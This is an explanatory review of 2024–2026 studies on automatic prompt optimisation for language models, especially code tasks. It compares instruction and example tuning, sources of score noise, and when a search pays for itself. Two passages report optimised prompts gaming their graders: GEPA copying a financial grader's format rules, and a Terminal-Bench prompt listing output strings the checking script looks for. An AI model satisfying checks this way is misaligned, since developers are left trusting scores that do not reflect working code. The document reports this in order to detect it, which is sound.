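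Some of the largest gains probably came from fixing something trivial. On a yes-or-no question about heart disease, MIPROv2 raised Llama 3.2 3B's score from 26.3% to 76.3%. Random answers would score about 50%, so the starting prompt must have been failing systematically, plausibly because many answers were in a form the scorer didn't accept.

The results for code are limited. On HumanEval, pipelines without optimisation did no better than a direct call. In the other two tasks in the code category, the model doesn't write programs but rates SWE-bench bug reports and their tests from 0 to 3. Tan and colleagues conclude that people still have to judge which combinations are worth trying. Their main charts also compare the baseline with the best program for each dataset. Because that program was chosen from more than ten, with several optimisers, part of its lead will be luck.

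But optimisation often saved money. GPT-4o mini with a good program and an optimiser scored 11.7% higher on average than a plain call to GPT-4o, at half the cost. On school-level maths, adding examples made GPT-4o mini 5% cheaper to run, because the answers were shorter and output tokens cost more than prompt tokens.

### Instructions or examples

A developer with a limited budget has to decide whether to spend it on the wording of the instruction or on the choice of examples. Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Teach Better or Show Smarter?*, gave both the same budget of 32 prompt evaluations. The tasks were more than 20 reasoning problems from the BIG-Bench Hard collection, and the examples were three answers that the model itself had got right. They started from the instruction "Let's think step by step" and kept 80% of the data for the final score. These are the average accuracies in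 percent:

| Model | Starting prompt | Best instruction | Best examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 60.3 | 68.1 | 72.9 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 63.1 | 65.9 | 75.8 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 75.1 | 80.4 | 83.3 | 85.0 |

Choosing examples worked better than rewriting the instruction for all three models. Doing both (last column) used up to twice as many evaluations, but when Wan and colleagues divided a fixed 32 evaluations between instructions and examples, every split worked better than using all 32 on either one. Optimised examples also lost less accuracy between validation and test tasks than optimised instructions did.

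Instructions and examples can overlap. In one task on adjective order, the best instruction an optimiser found contained four worked examples copied from the model's earlier mistakes. The full prompt scored 84.5%, compared with 71.0% without the examples and 80.5% with the examples alone.

Newer results, however, favour instructions alone. GEPA's instructions beat MIPROv2's mixture of instructions and examples on general tasks, and two later studies found a similar advantage on code. *SecureForge* (2026) reports that GEPA reduced security weaknesses in generated code significantly more than MIPRO did. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026) tested an agent that writes configuration files for cloud servers. GEPA raised the agent's success rate from 45.7% to 53.2% with only 80 rollouts. It solved 35 tasks that the optimiser SIMBA missed, and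 SIMBA solved 20 that GEPA missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time, so GEPA's lead over SIMBA is suggestive at best. The proposed explanation for GEPA's advantage is that an instruction can state a general rule, such as using only documented attributes, whereas an example mostly helps with tasks of a similar structure.

It is hard to say why the answer changed, because the models, tasks and optimisers all changed together. The models may be part of the reason, since examples had the smallest lead over instructions on Gemini 1.5 Flash, the newest model that Wan and colleagues tested in full. Better optimisers may also have contributed, since GEPA uses detailed records of failures and most of the 2024 methods used much less information.

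In *HERO*, Lu, Ossowski and colleagues (2026) report the most careful test for code so far. They compared their optimiser with GEPA, MIPROv2 and two others on database queries and on Python tasks from BigCodeBench and DSCodeBench, a data-science benchmark. Every method used GPT-5, started from the same prompt and had about the same number of rollouts, and the results were averaged over three runs. Their method did best, raising pass@1 by 7.6 points over the starting prompt.

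This method has two safeguards that the others lack in this form. First, it runs the old and new prompts on the same tasks and counts +1 for each task the new prompt fixes and −1 for each one it breaks. It accepts the new prompt only if the average is above a set margin, and runs extra rollouts on candidates that are still in doubt. This builds the logic of McNemar's test into the search. Second, it proposes prompts on one set of tasks, accepts them on another, and, when there is enough data, picks the final prompt on a third.

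Lu and colleagues then let the model revise each program using its execution results and a few retrieved solutions, without access to the hidden tests, which added 2.0 points. The two gains aren't quite comparable, because the search happens once and revision requires extra calls on every task. Still, they suggest that revision can improve results somewhat even with a tuned prompt, and that it is better to tune the prompt first.

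### Three kinds of headroom

GPT-5 gained from a search in that experiment, but strong models don't always. *Compile as Hypothesis* (Yang and Li, 2026) tested four kinds of optimiser, including GEPA, on the reasoning model Qwen3.8-Flash. It used the researchers' own tasks in financial analysis, contract extraction and maths, plus five public sets of maths and science questions, but no code generation. Each optimised prompt was compared with the original on the same day, and none of the four optimisers produced a significant gain. On the financial task, GEPA changed the score by 0.002.

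Search could also lower scores. When one of their own optimisers started from rules meant to suit the model, three runs on the financial task ended near 0.13, while the plain prompt scored 0.67.

Yang and Li explain the missing gains with three kinds of headroom. They use the word for any gap the model still has to close, which is broader than the part of its failures that a better prompt could remove:

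- Knowledge headroom is a gap in what the model knows. On 190 graduate-level science questions, GEPA went through 28 rounds without finding a prompt worth keeping.
- Physical headroom is a limit on length. With answers capped at 150 tokens, the financial score fell to 0.15 whichever optimiser they used.
- Protocol headroom covers format, interfaces and misread instructions. This is the only kind that they expect an optimiser to remove.

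For code, the third kind would include a function with the wrong name or explanatory text around the program. The claim about knowledge is too strong, though, because GEPA supplied the missing stiffness matrix in the FEM-Bench experiment. Tasks from a single repository often need the same facts, while general science questions rarely do.

The "no gain" result is also imprecise. By default, Yang and Li computed the final score on 20 examples. They treated changes within 0.01 as noise because repeated runs of the same prompt varied by about 0.007, but those runs used the same 20 examples. A different 20 could easily shift the score by several points. The evidence for no gain is stronger on the larger set of science questions.

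The one exception was the financial task, where GEPA raised the score of gpt-6 from 0.704 to 0.844, a gain of 0.14. (The paper also gives the second score as 0.891 in one place, which doesn't fit that gain.) The new prompt had a section of style rules with the exact summary format that the grader rewarded, and a warning that violations would score zero. GEPA had inferred part of the grading scheme from the feedback on failed answers. When Yang and Li removed this section, the score fell by 0.035. They attribute the other 0.105 to better task instructions, such as the order of calculations. So about a quarter of the gain came from fitting the prompt to the grader.

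The same thing can happen with code. In the Terminal-Bench experiment by Wang and colleagues, GEPA's prompt after the second round listed text that the checking script searches for in a statistics program's output, such as "SAMPLING FOR MODEL". An agent could satisfy that check by printing the words. A developer can catch this by reading the prompt, then delete whatever describes the test instead of the task and score the prompt again.

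They also found that scores from commercial services can change even when the prompt does not, which affects every comparison made through them. A gateway that was supposed to provide gpt-6 sometimes sent calls to a different model during outages, and another model on offer was Qwen3.8-Flash under a different name. Even without such a switch, one unchanged prompt scored 87% on the science questions and 65% two days later, then recovered. The scores of a search and a baseline run on different days could therefore differ by more than any optimiser in the study gained.

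### When scores can't separate the prompts

A search also fails if the candidate prompts are too alike for their scores to tell them apart. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, split the variation in scores into two parts. For N prompts with true pass rates pₙ on one task, and M responses per prompt, the expected variance of the scores is the sum of two terms. The first comes from luck in the responses:

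$$V_{\text{luck}} = \frac{N-1}{N^2 M}\sum_n p_n(1-p_n)$$

The second comes from real differences between the prompts, where p̄ is their average pass rate:

$$V_{\text{real}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n (p_n-\bar p)^2$$

If one prompt for the intervals task mentions shared endpoints and passes 95% of the time, and another doesn't and passes 60% of the time, the second term, the real difference between the prompts, is 0.031. With one response per prompt, the first term, which is due to luck, is larger at 0.072. With ten responses it falls to 0.007, and the better prompt is easier to identify. If the pass rates are instead 60% and 62%, the real difference contributes only 0.0001, and it would take about 1,200 responses per prompt before luck contributed as little. More responses help in both cases, but collecting enough of them is practical only in the first.

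Gao and colleagues saw the same pattern. Search worked on the instruction-following tasks of IFBench, where prompts differed a lot in performance, but on competition maths they differed little, and neither GEPA nor a method based on reinforcement learning improved the score. Adding more maths problems made things worse, because a prompt that helped with one problem hurt another and the differences cancelled out. Gao and colleagues therefore optimised on just two problems where the prompts differed most. The resulting prompt improved Qwen3-4B on other reasoning benchmarks, and it also helped a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that was not used in the search.

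That study did not include code tasks. If the pattern holds for code, search should work best on tasks that share conventions, like those of one repository, where a single rule helps many tasks. A mixed set of algorithm problems such as LiveCodeBench should be much harder to optimise for.

### Which edits help

Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, looked at the individual changes that optimisers make. They collected 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from MIPROv2 runs, along with the accuracy before and after each change, and labelled what the change had added. They then compared changes that added a given feature with changes that didn't, weighting the pairs so that the two groups started from similar prompts. Four associations survived a correction for testing many at once:

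| What the edit added | Type of task | Associated change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant or irrelevant text | Step-by-step sequences | −6.0 points |
| Requests for the model to monitor its own reasoning | Step-by-step sequences | +6.2 points |
| Reminders such as "make sure to" | Maths | −10.3 points |
| Requests to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 points |

These are correlations. Optimisers usually change several things in one edit, and they may add reminders when a prompt is already doing badly. The maths result also comes mostly from one dataset, MultiArith, where the unadjusted loss was 27.7 points, compared with 1.9 on GSM8K. The models already averaged 97% on maths, so an edit could raise the score only slightly but could lower it a lot.

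No benchmark in the analysis involved writing code, so the table lists things to test, not advice for programmers. The loss from asking for brevity seems the most likely to carry over to code, at least for models with built-in reasoning turned off, because a shorter answer leaves less room to work through a case like `[1, 10]` and `[2, 3]`.

Gong and Wen also checked whether prompts gained more when the model had more failures left to fix. The rank correlation was only 0.05, so a low starting score alone is a poor reason to expect a search to succeed.

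### When a search pays for itself

A prompt search costs money once, while examples, plans and repairs cost money on every call. This example assumes a developer with many tasks like `merge`, who pays $5 per million prompt tokens and $25 per million output tokens. A zero-shot call with a 200-token prompt and a 600-token answer costs 1.6 cents. The optimised prompt's instruction is 200 tokens longer, which adds 0.1 cents per call.

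The search runs the program 3,000 times, as in a MIPROv2 search with 40 trials and 200 validation tasks. At 1.7 cents per run, this costs $51. The model that writes the proposals costs another $9, bringing the total to $60.

For the alternatives, assume four examples of 300 tokens each, or a plan of 400 tokens. For repair, assume that 30% of first programs fail trusted tests, and that each failure leads to one more call with 1,000 prompt tokens and 800 output tokens. If every method solves the same share of tasks, the search becomes the cheapest option after this many calls:

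| Alternative to the search | Extra cost per call | Calls until the search is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Four fixed examples | 0.60 cents | 12,000 |
| One repair round after a failure | 0.75 cents | about 9,200 |
| A written plan | 1.00 cent | about 6,700 |

The figure for examples is the least stable. If the provider charges a tenth of the usual price for a prompt opening it has already processed, the search needs 120,000 calls to break even on price. If the examples shorten the average answer by 240 tokens, they cost nothing extra, and the search never breaks even.

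Methods rarely solve the same share of tasks, and a failed program usually costs more than the tokens that produced it. Let F be the price of the search, c the extra cost per call, p the pass rate, and v the cost of a failure, such as a developer's time to fix the code. The search pays for itself after

$$N = \frac{F}{c_{\text{other}} - c_{\text{search}} + v\,(p_{\text{search}} - p_{\text{other}})}$$

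calls, provided that the bottom of the fraction is positive. Suppose a failure costs $1 and the alternative is the zero-shot prompt, with no extra cost. A search that gains 7.6 points, as in Lu and colleagues' experiment, pays for itself after 800 calls. One that gains two points needs about 3,200. If it gains nothing, as on most of Yang and Li's tasks, it never pays.

At the same price per failure, a repair round that raises the pass rate by two points is worth 2 cents per call and costs 0.75 cents, so it saves money from the first call. But it needs tests the developer can trust for every task, while a search needs them only for the sample tasks.

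Confirming a small gain can cost as much as the search. At a 90% pass rate, detecting a two-point gain takes about 1,700 held-out tasks, and running both prompts on them would cost another $56. Comparing the prompts task by task requires fewer tasks.

The calls also have to be made before the prompt goes out of date. At 100 calls a day, 12,000 calls take four months, and a developer may well switch models before then. Some optimised prompts carry over to a new model, as Gao and colleagues' did, but in Faisal and colleagues' experiments a prompt made for another model gave only about a third of the gain. Before paying for a new search, it makes sense to test the old prompt and the zero-shot prompt on the new model, using the same tasks on the same day.
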